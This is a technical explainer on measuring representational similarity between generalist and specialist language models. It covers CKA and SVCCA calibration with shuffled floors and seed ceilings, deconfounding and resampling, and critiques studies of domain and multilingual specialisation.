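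Calibration can change a study's conclusion. Gröger and co-authors reexamined the claim that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow. When the number of inputs stays the same, wider models get higher similarity scores by chance, so they can look more alike even without converging. After calibration, the apparent convergence in CKA and similar measures largely disappeared, although inputs that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in another.

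The test assumes that any row could be swapped with any other if the models were unrelated. Tokens from the same review violate this assumption, so a researcher with one row per token should take the same number of tokens from each review and shuffle whole reviews.

A score above the shuffled floor is weak evidence, because a random shuffle also breaks up any groups in the data. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026), a study of similarity across modalities, replaced every row's partner with a semantically similar one. Linear CKA fell only from 0.703 to 0.644, compared with 0.009 for a random shuffle, so about 91% of the similarity above the floor remained. Shuffling only within groups, such as reviews of similar length or inputs with the same instruction template, gives a stricter floor, which includes similarity due to these groups.

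### The ceiling: same domain, different seed

The ceiling is the score between two specialists trained on the same domain with different random seeds. It can be far below 1. *Unraveling Syntax* trained sets of 30 small transformers from scratch on the same artificial grammar, changing only the seed. Average linear CKA across the 435 pairs in each set was about 0.25 in the attention layers and between 0.47 and 0.54 in the feed-forward layers. A generalist that scored 0.25 with one of these models in the attention layers would be about as similar to it as another model trained on the same data with a different seed. If the ceiling were assumed to be 1, the same score would look like strong evidence of a difference.

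The training recipe also affects the ceiling. When two-layer models were trained on part of the grammar for their first 20 epochs, average similarity in the attention layers rose from 0.249 to 0.303, so a ceiling from another study is of little use. If the generalist and specialist started from the same weights, the two specialists should too.

The generalist can score above the ceiling. For example, training on more text might give it more stable representations than either specialist has, so each specialist could resemble the generalist more than it resembles the other specialist. The researcher should report such a score without capping it.

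### Specialists for the wrong domain

Suppose the generalist's similarity score on book reviews is 0.80 with the Books specialist and 0.78 with the Electronics specialist. Only the 0.02 difference could be specific to books, and it might disappear with a different set of reviews.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* found that robot-control models with discrete and continuous outputs differed most at their last layer. It also compared four continuous-output models fine-tuned on different sets of tasks. Their last-layer cosine similarities were 0.973 to 0.992, compared with at most 0.938 between the two output formats, so the output format affected that layer more than the tasks did. Without the second comparison, the last-layer difference could have been mistaken for adaptation to particular robot tasks.

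The wrong specialist's hidden states could differ from the generalist's because it handles unfamiliar text badly, in which case the excess would partly measure vocabulary. An Electronics specialist, for example, predicts book reviews less accurately, and words like "protagonist" may be rare in its training data. Using several wrong domains helps, especially if one is close to books, such as film reviews. If the excess is large for Electronics but disappears for films, the generalist's representations are at most specific to reviews of stories. Reporting each specialist's loss on the book reviews also helps.

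### Rescaling between floor and ceiling

Let $s_\ell$ be the score between the generalist and the matching specialist at layer $\ell$, $f_\ell$ the average shuffled score and $c_\ell$ the ceiling. The rescaled score is

$$r_\ell = \frac{s_\ell - f_\ell}{c_\ell - f_\ell}.$$

It is 0 when the two models are no more similar than chance, and 1 when they are as similar as two specialists for the same domain. If $w_\ell$ is the score between the generalist and a wrong-domain specialist, and its shuffled floor is the same, the excess on this scale is

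$$e_\ell = \frac{s_\ell - w_\ell}{c_\ell - f_\ell}.$$

The following numbers are invented to show how rescaling can reverse the order of two layers.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist and Books specialist, $s$ | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Shuffled rows, $f$ | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Two Books specialists, $c$ | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Generalist and Electronics specialist, $w$ | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Rescaled score, $r$ | 0.60 | 0.80 |
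| Excess over the wrong domain, $e$ | 0.04 | 0.30 |

At layer 2, $r = (0.78 - 0.48)/(0.98 - 0.48) = 0.60$. At layer 11, $r = (0.53 - 0.05)/(0.65 - 0.05) = 0.80$. After rescaling, layer 11 is closer to its ceiling than layer 2, and nearly all of the similarity specific to books is at layer 11. The raw scores suggest instead that the generalist resembles the Books specialist mainly in the early layers.

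Rescaling doesn't work well if the ceiling and floor are close together. With a gap of 0.04, an error of 0.01 in the raw score changes the rescaled score by 0.25. Researchers should therefore plot the raw score, floor and ceiling alongside the rescaled profile, and leave out the rescaled score at layers where the gap is no larger than the uncertainty.

### When the inputs themselves resemble one another

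Two models can arrange inputs similarly because the inputs already have that arrangement. For example, two reviews that share most of their words will probably get similar hidden states in the first layers of almost any network. Shuffling can't detect this, because it removes the similarity that comes from the inputs along with any that comes from the models.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of image classifiers on 20 photographs. CKA was 0.99 between two random networks, made by adding strong noise to a trained network's weights, but only 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it.

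Their correction removes the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs can explain. Let $K$ be the generalist's Gram matrix and $K^0$ the table of similarities between the inputs themselves. A linear regression finds how much of $K^0$ to subtract:

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}K^0_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} (K^0_{ij})^2}.$$

The researcher does the same for the specialist's matrix $L$, removes any negative eigenvalues from both results (a Gram matrix can't have any), and computes CKA as usual. In the photograph example, the corrected score was higher for the trained pair (0.72) than for the random networks (0.43), as one would expect.

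For example, suppose that $K^0$ accounts for 90% of the squared size of both models' centred Gram matrices, and that the remaining parts are unrelated. CKA would be 0.90. Subtracting the input's contribution would leave the two matrices with nothing in common, so the corrected score would be 0 before the eigenvalue step.

The correction works best in early layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether they could distinguish pairs of trained image classifiers from pairs of random ones, in networks with eight blocks of layers. In the fourth block, the corrected measure identified every trained pair, while plain CKA identified either none or 28%, depending on how they made the random networks. In the last four blocks, the corrected measure identified at most 4%. Removing the previous layer's similarities instead of the input's raised the share identified to 78% in the fifth block for one kind of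 random network, but did worse in the fourth block for the other kind. It also measures something different, because it discards whatever the earlier layers contributed.

They also fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, expecting it to change more for languages less like English. The rank correlation between each language's similarity to English and the fine-tuned model's similarity to its parent was −0.36 with CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version of CKA. This is a large improvement by their own criterion, but the criterion is doubtful because XLM-RoBERTa had already learned all four languages in pretraining. Four languages are also too few to establish a general pattern.

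To apply the correction to text, a researcher has to choose how to represent the input, such as by word counts or by the average of the tokens' starting vectors. Either choice can remove too much. Legal judgments about eviction share words because they share a subject, so subtracting word similarity would also remove some of the legal content that both models represent. The wrong-domain comparison is a useful check because all the specialists process the same text. Similarity that comes from the text alone should therefore raise the matching and wrong-domain scores by about the same amount.

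### How much the scores could vary

A profile computed from 2,500 reviews would look slightly different with another 2,500. Bootstrapping estimates this variation by repeatedly resampling the existing reviews with replacement and recomputing the scores. Each draw should take a whole review rather than individual tokens.

The usual bootstrap inflates CKA because each sample includes some documents more than once, and a document always matches its own copy in both models. These copies act like the diagonal entries of the Gram matrix, which cause CKA's small-sample bias, and they roughly double that bias. With 500 inputs and an effective dimension of 50, unrelated models would score about 0.17 instead of 0.09. Debiased CKA wouldn't fix this, because it removes only the diagonal.

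Drawing half of the documents without replacement avoids the repeats. For a simple average, results vary about as much between random halves as between full-sized sets of new documents, so the researcher can use that variation as an estimate of uncertainty. Halving the sample also raises SVCCA and plain CKA, so each half needs its own shuffled floor. The researcher should measure every layer on the same half each time. Errors at nearby layers tend to move together, and using different halves would hide how uncertain the difference between two layers is.

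Training the models again with different seeds shows how much a profile varies between training runs, which resampling documents doesn't measure. If three generalist and specialist pairs trained with different seeds give clearly different profiles, a narrow resampling interval for any one of them is misleading.

### Putting an interval on a boundary

Claims about location often divide a model into groups of layers, for example by saying that specialisation starts after layer 10. To put an interval on that number, the researcher first needs a rule that finds the boundary without human judgment. A simple rule fits the profile with two flat levels and chooses the split that leaves the smallest squared error:

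$$\hat b = \arg\min_b \left[\sum_{\ell \le b}(r_\ell - \bar r_{\le b})^2 + \sum_{\ell > b}(r_\ell - \bar r_{> b})^2\right].$$

Here $\bar r_{\le b}$ and $\bar r_{>b}$ are the average scores up to and after layer $b$. The researcher applies the rule to each half-sample and records the resulting boundary. In an invented example with 32 layers and 1,000 half-samples, the boundary might fall after layer 10 in 520 half-samples, after layer 11 in 310, after layer 12 in 100, and after layer 18 in 70. The 95% interval runs from 10 to 18, but the counts are more informative because they show that the boundary is likely to fall after layers 10 to 12 and much less likely to fall after layer 18.

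The rule always returns a boundary, even if the profile doesn't have one. If similarity falls in a straight line from layer 1 to layer 32, the best split is in the middle, after layer 16. Resampling could put the boundary there nearly every time and give a narrow interval around a transition that doesn't exist. The researcher should also fit a straight line, then check whether the line or the step better predicts the profile of a pair trained with another seed. If the step isn't better, the result is a gradual change with no boundary.

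### Comparing every layer with every other layer

A layer profile can miss similarities between layers at different depths, because it compares only layers with the same number. Suppose the generalist takes two more layers than the specialist to represent a review's topic, so that its layer 8 has a CKA of 0.9 with the specialist's layer 6 but only 0.6 with the specialist's layer 8. In the profile, the models would seem to diverge at layer 8, even though they form similar representations at different depths.

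A researcher can compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other. For two 32-layer models, this takes 1,024 scores, but the researcher still extracts the hidden states only once. The layer profile is the diagonal of the resulting grid. If the highest scores lie along a line above or below the diagonal, one model is reaching similar states later than the other.

The grid also shows whether a high score is specific to one layer. If the generalist's layer 5 is about equally similar to each of the specialist's layers 3 to 12, the comparison can match it only to that range.

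Comparing layers with the same number is sometimes the right choice. When Cui and colleagues compared every layer of image classifiers trained on the same data from different starting weights, each layer best matched the layer with the same number. Models fine-tuned from one parent start with their layers aligned, so they should usually show the same pattern, but a generalist and a specialist trained separately from scratch might not. Averaging the same-number scores into a single figure loses even more information, including which layers changed. *VLA-Trace* (2026) uses this average to measure how much training changed a robot-control model between two checkpoints, and it suits that purpose.

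Searching the grid for the best match introduces a new bias, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than their average. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2. Deeper models can therefore appear more similar just because they have more pairs to search. Correlations between real layers reduce this effect but don't eliminate it. Gröger and colleagues correct for it by repeating the search after every shuffle and comparing the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. Each shuffle should be the same for all of a model's layers, so that the correlations between them stay intact.

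### Tests with known answers

These checks can show that a score is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that the measure responds to the differences a researcher cares about. To test that, researchers apply the measure to models whose similarities or differences they already know.

In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) were the first to test similarity measures by comparing their scores with differences in how well classifiers performed on the representations. Of the three measures they tested, orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance, did well overall.

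*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) expanded this approach to 24 measures and six tests, covering language, images and graphs. Two tests check whether models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can tell apart groups of models trained with different amounts of label noise, shortcuts (artificial clues to the right answer) or altered training examples. The last checks whether layers of the same model look less similar the further apart they are.

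Linear CKA ranked first overall in the tests on language models, while SVCCA didn't stand out. But CKA ranked only eighth for images and 11th for graphs, and it did poorly on some of the language tests. The table gives the scores for BERT models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. A score of 1 is perfect in every row.

| What the measure should detect | Linear CKA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Best of 24 |
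|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.33 | 0.35 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.32 | 0.56 |
| Label noise in training | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Reliance on shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Altered training examples | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shortcut test probably most resembles a comparison of generalists and specialists, because it checks whether a measure can distinguish models that learned to use different features. CKA and SVCCA both did badly on it. Measures that compare close neighbours scored highest, at 0.64, which is another reason to report neighbour overlap alongside the main scores. The accuracy results are less worrying, because those models differed only in their seeds and their accuracies may have been too close for any measure to distinguish.

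All the tests except the one on distance between layers use only the final layer, so those tests provide little evidence about whether a measure can find the depth at which two models diverge. Klabunde and colleagues also caution that models with identical behaviour can still work differently inside, so even a carefully designed test may be wrong about which models are similar.

A more direct test is to decide in advance where two models will diverge. A researcher freezes layers 1 to 8 of a 12-layer parent and fine-tunes only layers 9 to 12, once to make a generalist and once to make a specialist. The two models' hidden states are then identical up to layer 8, so any method that places the boundary earlier is wrong. Similarity may fall slowly after layer 8, and the method might place the boundary at layer 10 or 11 instead. The size of that error indicates how precisely the method can locate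 specialisation in models where the answer is unknown.

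## What the comparison shows about text domains

Zhao and colleagues trained every model in their 2022 study of product reviews from scratch, so general pretraining can't explain their results. But their numbers are hard to interpret because they did not report a shuffled floor, a same-domain ceiling or any scores for the wrong specialist.

### The Amazon experiment

The domains were the five Amazon categories with the most reviews: Books; Clothing, Shoes and Jewelry; Electronics; Home and Kitchen; and Movies and TV. Reviews in these categories have a similar structure and purpose but different vocabulary. The generalist, a BERT-base model, trained on 10,000 reviews from each domain. Each specialist started from the same weights as the generalist and trained on only the 10,000 reviews from its own domain. All the models learned to predict masked words.

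The researchers repeated this at five widths, from 10% to 100% of BERT's 768 dimensions, and with four amounts of data, from 1,000 to 20,000 reviews per domain. For each of the 20 combinations, they ran 2,500 held-out reviews from a domain through the generalist and the matching specialist and computed SVCCA.

The researchers also tracked every layer during training, at full width and with the standard 10,000 reviews. SVCCA similarity fell further in higher layers, almost exactly in order of depth. They then concentrated on the embedding layer, which has one vector per word regardless of context, and layer 12, the last, so most of the results compare only these two depths.

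The table gives the SVCCA scores between the full-width generalist and the Books specialist. Domain-specific words, such as "bookshelves" and "autobiographical", are those that appear in at least 20 reviews in one domain and no more than 10 in the other four combined.

| Books, full width | 10% of data | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer, all words | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
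| Last layer, all words | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Last layer, domain-specific words | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Zhao and colleagues state that more data lowers similarity at both layers and at every width. This is roughly true of the embedding layer. At the last layer, the score drops as the share of data grows from 10% to 50% and then rises slightly, and at half width it rises from 0.35 to 0.45.

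With the standard amount of data, the embedding layers of the generalist and the Books specialist are most similar in the widest models, while their last layers are least similar in those models.

| Width | Generalist's validation loss | Embedding layer, all words | Last layer, all words | Last layer, domain-specific words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 2.75 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
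| 50% | 2.45 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 2.44 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 2.44 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

The researchers repeated part of the experiment on WikiSum, a collection of how-to guides, and found similar trends. They used only its Health domain because of the computation required. Between the narrowest and widest models, similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.85 at the embedding layer and fell from 0.56 to 0.34 at the last layer. For domain-specific words at the last layer, similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.55, a smaller increase than for Books.

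### From similarity to stored information

Zhao and colleagues reason that because the Books specialist was trained only on book reviews, a generalist that resembles it must store information specific to books. They conclude that the generalist stores more domain information in its lower layers, and that wider generalists store more of it in the embedding layer and less in the last layer, except for domain-specific words. In their view, a large generalist tends to "preserve a copy" of the smaller specialists.

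A low similarity score is ambiguous, but the validation losses help to interpret it. With the standard data, the loss hardly changes between half width and full width, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the score of 0.36. The full-width generalist probably predicts book reviews about as well as it can from this much data, even though its last layer doesn't resemble the specialist's.

High scores are ambiguous too, since the generalist might resemble the Books specialist only because any two models of English reviews would be similar. The scores for all words suggest this is a real possibility, because they are nearly the same in all five domains, ranging from 0.82 to 0.84 at the embedding layer and from 0.32 to 0.37 at the last layer.

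The results also don't fit the general claim in Zhao's thesis that generalist models consistently diverge from specialists in lower layers and converge with them in upper layers. Zhao reports a similar pattern for Llama 2, but in the review models similarity falls with depth.

### The least trained models look most alike

The highest last-layer SVCCA score for Books, 0.79, is between the narrowest generalist and specialist trained on the least data. That generalist's loss was 6.05, equivalent to choosing among about 425 equally likely words, compared with 11 words for the full-width generalist trained on the standard data. A simple explanation for the high score is that the narrow generalist and specialist had both stayed close to their shared starting weights. If SVCCA measured stored domain information, the worst model would have the most information about books in its last layer.

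Across all 20 combinations of width and data size, the generalist's last-layer similarity to the Books specialist tends to be higher when the generalist's loss is higher (correlation 0.91). The apparent effect of width on the last layer therefore largely reflects how well the models had learned. With 10% of the data, similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.44 as the models got wider, and the loss fell from 6.05 to 4.01.

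The three widest models with 200% of the data allow a fairer comparison, because their losses are almost equal (2.14 to 2.16). From half width to full width, similarity for all words rose from 0.62 to 0.77 at the embedding layer and fell from 0.45 to 0.38 at the last layer. For domain-specific words, similarity at the last layer rose from 0.56 to 0.66. So width seems to have some effect even when models predict about equally well. But models with equal loss may not have moved equally far from their starting weights. A wider network can often fit the same data with smaller changes to each weight, which would keep its embedding layer closer to the shared starting point.

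Zhao and colleagues' check with untrained models is inconclusive because those models didn't share starting weights. The gap between the first and last layers was 0.139 for the untrained models, compared with 0.428 for the trained pair.

### Domain-specific words come from the same reviews

The strongest evidence for a specialist-like representation is the score for Books words at the last layer, 0.66 compared with 0.36 for all words. But the two models learned these words from mostly the same text. A Books word such as "bookshelves" has to appear in at least 20 Books reviews and in no more than ten others, so at least two-thirds of the reviews containing it in the generalist's training data were also in the specialist's. For a word equally common in all five domains, the share would be only a fifth.

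The generalist may therefore resemble the specialist on "bookshelves" because both models learned the word from nearly the same sentences. That would be an effect of the training data, but it wouldn't require the generalist to have a separate representation of the Books domain. Shared sentences can't explain why the score rises with width, because the data are the same at every width.

### Rare words and the chance level

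The chance level for SVCCA rises with the number of dimensions kept and falls with the number of inputs. The chance level can't explain the last-layer trend across all words, because those scores fall as width increases, while the chance level rises. Domain-specific words are much rarer, and their scores vary far more between domains. The table gives the scores at full width with the standard data.

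| Domain | Embedding layer, all words | Embedding layer, domain-specific words | Last layer, all words | Last layer, domain-specific words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Clothing | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Electronics | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Home | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Movies | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.76 |

The embedding-layer score of 0.41 for Clothing words is almost certainly an artefact, because it is the same for all four amounts of data, although the largest data set is 20 times the size of the smallest. At 75% width, the score is 0.55 for all four.

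The number of distinct words would explain this. Every occurrence of a word has the same vector at the embedding layer, so if the test reviews contain 316 distinct Clothing words, the centred vectors span at most 315 dimensions. These dimensions are the same in both models, whatever the models have learned, so SVCCA finds 315 perfect correlations. The researchers chose which directions to keep using all words, which would leave nearly 768 of them. The remaining directions have a correlation of 0, and the average is

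$$\frac{315}{768} = 0.41.$$

At 75% width, the same calculation gives $315/576 = 0.55$. At half width, it gives 0.82, close to the actual scores of 0.79. The count of 316 is inferred from the scores, but an explanation based on learning would be unlikely to give the same score for every data set.

This also makes the high scores in other domains weaker evidence that the models are similar. If a domain has only slightly more distinct words than the layer has dimensions, the correlations will be close to 1 even for unrelated models. The scores for Home and Movies words at full width hardly change with the amount of data, which suggests they may be inflated in this way.

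At the last layer, each occurrence of a word has its own vector because the context differs, so the number of tokens matters instead. The score for Clothing words is 0.59 at a quarter of the full width, then 0.69, 0.78 and 0.87 as the models get wider. The scores for Books words at the same widths are 0.44, 0.56, 0.61 and 0.66. Chance correlations could explain part of these increases. With 1,500 independent tokens, unrelated models that kept nearly every direction would score about 0.31, 0.44, 0.55 and 0.65.

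With 15,000 tokens, unrelated models would score only 0.19 at full width, so the number of tokens is crucial. Zhao and colleagues report that a Books word occurs 75 times on average, but not how many such tokens are in the test reviews. The embedding-layer scores imply at least 700 distinct Books words, so the test reviews probably contain well over 1,500 of these tokens. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole Books score of 0.66, but it could explain much more of the score for Clothing, which has fewer distinct words.

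### Whether the models predict the same words

Zhao and colleagues compared examples from half-width and full-width models to check whether similar hidden states come with similar behaviour. For the embedding layer, they listed the five nearest neighbours of six words in the generalist and in a specialist. The two models' lists had 6 of 30 words in common at half width and 20 of 30 at full width, which supports the finding that the embedding layers become more alike as width increases.

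The evidence for the last layer is much weaker. If the SVCCA trends extended to the models' predictions, wider models would agree more on masked domain-specific words and less on masked general ones. The paper gives six examples, and the table shows how many of the top five predictions the generalist and the specialist share.

| Masked word | Type | Shared at half width | Shared at full width | As expected? |
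|---|---|---|---|---|
| routers | Domain-specific | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| salad | Domain-specific | 4 | 1 | No |
| joker | Domain-specific | 2 | 1 | No |
| apart | General | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| worry | General | 2 | 4 | No |
| suggested | General | 1 | 4 | No |

The two examples in the main text fit the expected pattern, but all four in the appendix go against it. Six sentences are too few to refute the claim, but they don't support it. Averaging the overlap in predictions over all 2,500 test reviews would be a much better test.

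### Runs that would settle the question

The design rules out inherited pretraining, differences in architecture and memorised test reviews as explanations. Each test set also contained reviews from only one domain, so separation between domains can't have raised the scores.

Two important checks need no further training: comparing the generalist with specialists for the wrong domain, and shuffling the rows of domain-specific tokens. The other explanations could be tested by training three more Books specialists.

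| | Same Books reviews as the generalist | 10,000 new Books reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the generalist | Existing specialist | Tests shared sentences |
| Different starting weights | Tests the shared start | Removes both |

If the score for Books words fell from 0.66 to 0.40 with new reviews and the same starting weights, shared sentences would account for most of the difference between domain-specific and general words. If it fell only with different starting weights, the shared starting weights would be the main cause. The specialist with both new reviews and different starting weights is the strictest test. If it still resembled the generalist more than the Electronics specialist did on the same Books words, the generalist would have something specific to books that didn't depend on shared starting weights or sentences. The two new specialists with different starting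 weights should have different random seeds from each other, so that the score between them gives a ceiling.

### Medical, legal, code and mathematics models

More recent studies mostly compare large models that share a pretrained parent, so they show what additional training changed.

Random variation can account for much of the difference between two adapted models. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) trained French medical models from one parent and compared them with linear CKA on 500 held-out texts. One model predicted masked words throughout, while another switched to predicting the next word for most of its training. Their overall divergence, defined as $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, was 56.5%. The divergence was still 49.7% between two models that both predicted masked words throughout, saw the same data in the same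 order, and differed only in dropout and the choice of masked words.

So a CKA of about 0.5 between a general and a medical model might reflect only ordinary variation between training runs. The overall average also hid a clear pattern by depth. In layers 0 to 7, changing the training objective caused more than nine times as much divergence as changing the seed. This comparison isolates the effect of the objective rather than medical text, but the same seed control would be useful in any study of domains.

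These studies also don't agree on where adaptation has the most effect:

- Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, gave general models about 27 billion tokens of additional training focused on mathematics, code and science. Using CKA on three of the models, they found that the effect on representations differed from model to model.
- *Logic Before Language* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with one that first learned from formal logic. After both had trained on a large amount of ordinary text, CKA between them was lowest in the middle layers, particularly layers 4 to 9.
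- Wang, He and Ling, in *From Behavior to Geometry*, adapted language models to new domains with LoRA and tested them on choosing the right sense of a word. They used interventions and geometric measures instead of CKA, and found new directions for separating the senses in the middle layers.
- *MedProb* (2026) uses probes to compare medical models that process both images and text with their general counterparts. BioMed-InternVL3-1B was slightly ahead of the general model through much of the early and middle layers but behind it at the end. LLaVA-Med-7B and LLaVA-7B were almost the same at every depth.

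Some of this disagreement may come from the different measures, since a property can become easier to decode with a probe at a layer where CKA has barely changed. But the results in *PRISM* and *MedProb* vary between models even with the same measure, so there is little support for a fixed "domain layer" shared by all language models.

Medical fine-tuning can also leave much of the parent model's structure intact. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which decompose hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The directions for 17 categories of clinical concepts in the fine-tuned II-Medical-8B had an average cosine similarity of 0.835 with those in its parent. Across all the models tested, single features could distinguish the categories almost equally well at every depth covered, including the earliest layers. If a medical specialist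 and its parent represent these categories similarly, the similarity mostly reflects what was learned in pretraining.

SVCCA and CKA can also miss one of the most visible effects of fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, which researchers can interpret to identify the subject. If fine-tuning only adds the same vector to every hidden state at a layer, the centring step in SVCCA and CKA removes it, and both scores are exactly 1. A law-only model could therefore carry a clear trace of its training on every input and still appear identical to its parent. Plotting the distance between the two models' average hidden states alongside the similarity scores would reveal the shift.

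Across several model families, legal and medical models show consistent shifts away from the base and instruction-tuned versions, but the size and significance of the shifts vary by model. Each shift is the distance between the centres of two models' activations after reduction to two principal components, so it can't be compared directly with a CKA score.

The size of a change in CKA does not reliably show how much a model's abilities have improved. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) uses final-layer CKA to compare the original Llama-3-8B with versions trained further on different kinds of text. Scientific papers from arXiv caused the greatest average divergence. Models that had diverged more reached a lower loss in further training but had higher perplexity on held-out text. In *PRISM*, reinforcement learning after the additional training left CKA above 0.998 but raised scores on GPQA-Diamond,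 a test of expert-level science questions, by 17 to 28 points when the additional training had included science data.

*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* reports the CKA between Python and three other programming languages within the same model, averaged over the middle layers. The score was 0.650 for CodeLlama-7B and 0.523 for its Python specialist, which suggests that further training on Python made the model represent Python less like the other languages. But CodeLlama-13B scored 0.997, so the two sizes of the general code model differed far more than the generalist and the specialist did. Comparing the two 7B models on the same Python programs would better show where specialisation arises. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses a more suitable set-up, computing CKA layer by layer on both programming problems and ordinary web text.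 A change that appears only on the programming problems is more likely to be specific to code.

General models also separate domains without specialist training. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) measures the standard deviation of hidden states on 12 data sets. In Mistral-7B, the domains stayed distinct throughout the second half of the layers, although mathematics and medicine overlapped. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' claim that lower layers store more domain information, because the two studies measure different things. A generalist model can distinguish medical text from legal text in its upper layers and still represent the medical text quite differently than a medical specialist model does.

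## What it shows about languages

In a multilingual model, the subpopulations are languages, and the natural specialists are monolingual models. With dozens of languages, pairwise scores are hard to compare. SVCCA finds a separate set of the generalist's directions for each language, so French and Finnish could both score 0.6 against their specialists while depending on completely different directions. Comparing the specialists with each other would take 528 pairs for 33 languages, and would require parallel text (the same sentences in every language) because a Finnish model isn't trained on French.

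### Factoring 33 languages together

*A Joint Matrix Factorization Analysis of Multilingual Representations* (Zhao, Ziser and colleagues, 2023) analyzes all 33 languages at once with parallel factor analysis 2 (PARAFAC2), a 1972 method that factors several matrices together.

1. For each language $\ell$, run the same words through the generalist and that language's specialist to get the matrices $Y_\ell$ and $Z_\ell$. Then compute the cross-covariance matrix $\Omega_\ell = Z_\ell^\top Y_\ell$. An entry is large when a neuron in the specialist and a neuron in the generalist vary together across words.
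2. Factor all 33 matrices jointly:
$$\Omega_\ell \approx U_\ell \Sigma_\ell V^\top.$$
The columns of $V$ are directions in the generalist's hidden states, and every language has to use the same ones. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ weights these directions for language $\ell$, and $U_\ell$ maps them to that language's specialist. Requiring $U_\ell^\top U_\ell$ to be the same for all languages makes the solution unique.
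3. Read the diagonal of $\Sigma_\ell$ as the language's signature. Its average measures how strongly the generalist represents the language overall.

The full signature contains more information than its average. Suppose there are two shared directions, with signatures of (0.6, 0.1) for French, (0.5, 0.2) for Spanish and (0.1, 0.6) for Finnish. All three average 0.35, but the cosine similarity is 0.98 between French and Spanish and 0.32 between French and Finnish.

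Signatures are not normalised the way SVCCA and CKA are. For centred hidden states, the squared entries of $\Omega_\ell$ add up to the numerator of linear CKA, but PARAFAC2 does not divide by anything like CKA's denominator. A language can therefore have a low signature because its hidden states vary little, even if the generalist and specialist arrange them identically.

Zhao and colleagues trained all the models from scratch on Wikipedia, with about 30 million tokens per language. The generalist used the architecture of XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), and the specialists used that of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Both have 12 layers and 768 dimensions, but the generalist has 12 attention heads and the specialists eight. Each model trained for up to 150,000 steps, with 64 sequences per step for the generalist and eight for each specialist. If all the models ran for the full 150,000 steps, a specialist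 would process about four times as many sequences in its own language as the generalist would.

The test words came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences with grammatical annotations. The researchers used these annotations to factor the matrices separately for 17 categories, such as tense, number and gender, at the embedding layer and all 12 layers above it.

### Depth, script and grammar

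The average signature generally fell with depth. A test for steady trends found a significant decline in 28 languages, all except Arabic, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Swedish. But the test treats layers as independent observations, which they aren't, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

The averages for different languages moved closer together up to layer 6 and then spread out again. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the middle layers align languages in a shared, language-neutral subspace. However, two languages can have the same average but rely on different directions, as French and Finnish do in the example. The factorisation can't test for a shared subspace either, because it forces every language to use the same $V$. A better test would be to compare its error with that of a separate factorisation for each language. If the separate ones fit much better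 at layer 12 but hardly better at layer 6, the languages probably do share more of their subspace in the middle layers.

Chinese and Japanese had lower average signatures than the other languages. Converting both to Latin letters and retraining the models moved their averages closer to the rest at every layer except the embedding layer. This is good evidence that script matters, because the languages stayed the same. It doesn't show that logograms are the cause, since romanisation also changes the number of distinct characters and how the tokeniser splits words.

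Across all the languages, the average signature correlated at −0.65 with the number of distinct characters, although Chinese and Japanese may account for much of that. When the researchers replaced their generalist with the publicly released XLM-R, the correlation was again −0.65 and the trend across the middle layers was similar. XLM-R had its own starting weights, so a shared start can't explain these results.

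Most grammatical categories followed the same decline with depth. Comparison (as in "big" and "bigger") and polarity (negation) stayed fairly level, but each applied to less than 1% of the words. At the embedding layer, languages with more words annotated for person had higher signatures for that category, with a correlation of 0.62. By layer 11, the correlation was −0.48. Zhao and colleagues conclude that upper layers depend less on frequency, but the negative correlation means that signatures at layer 11 were still related to it.

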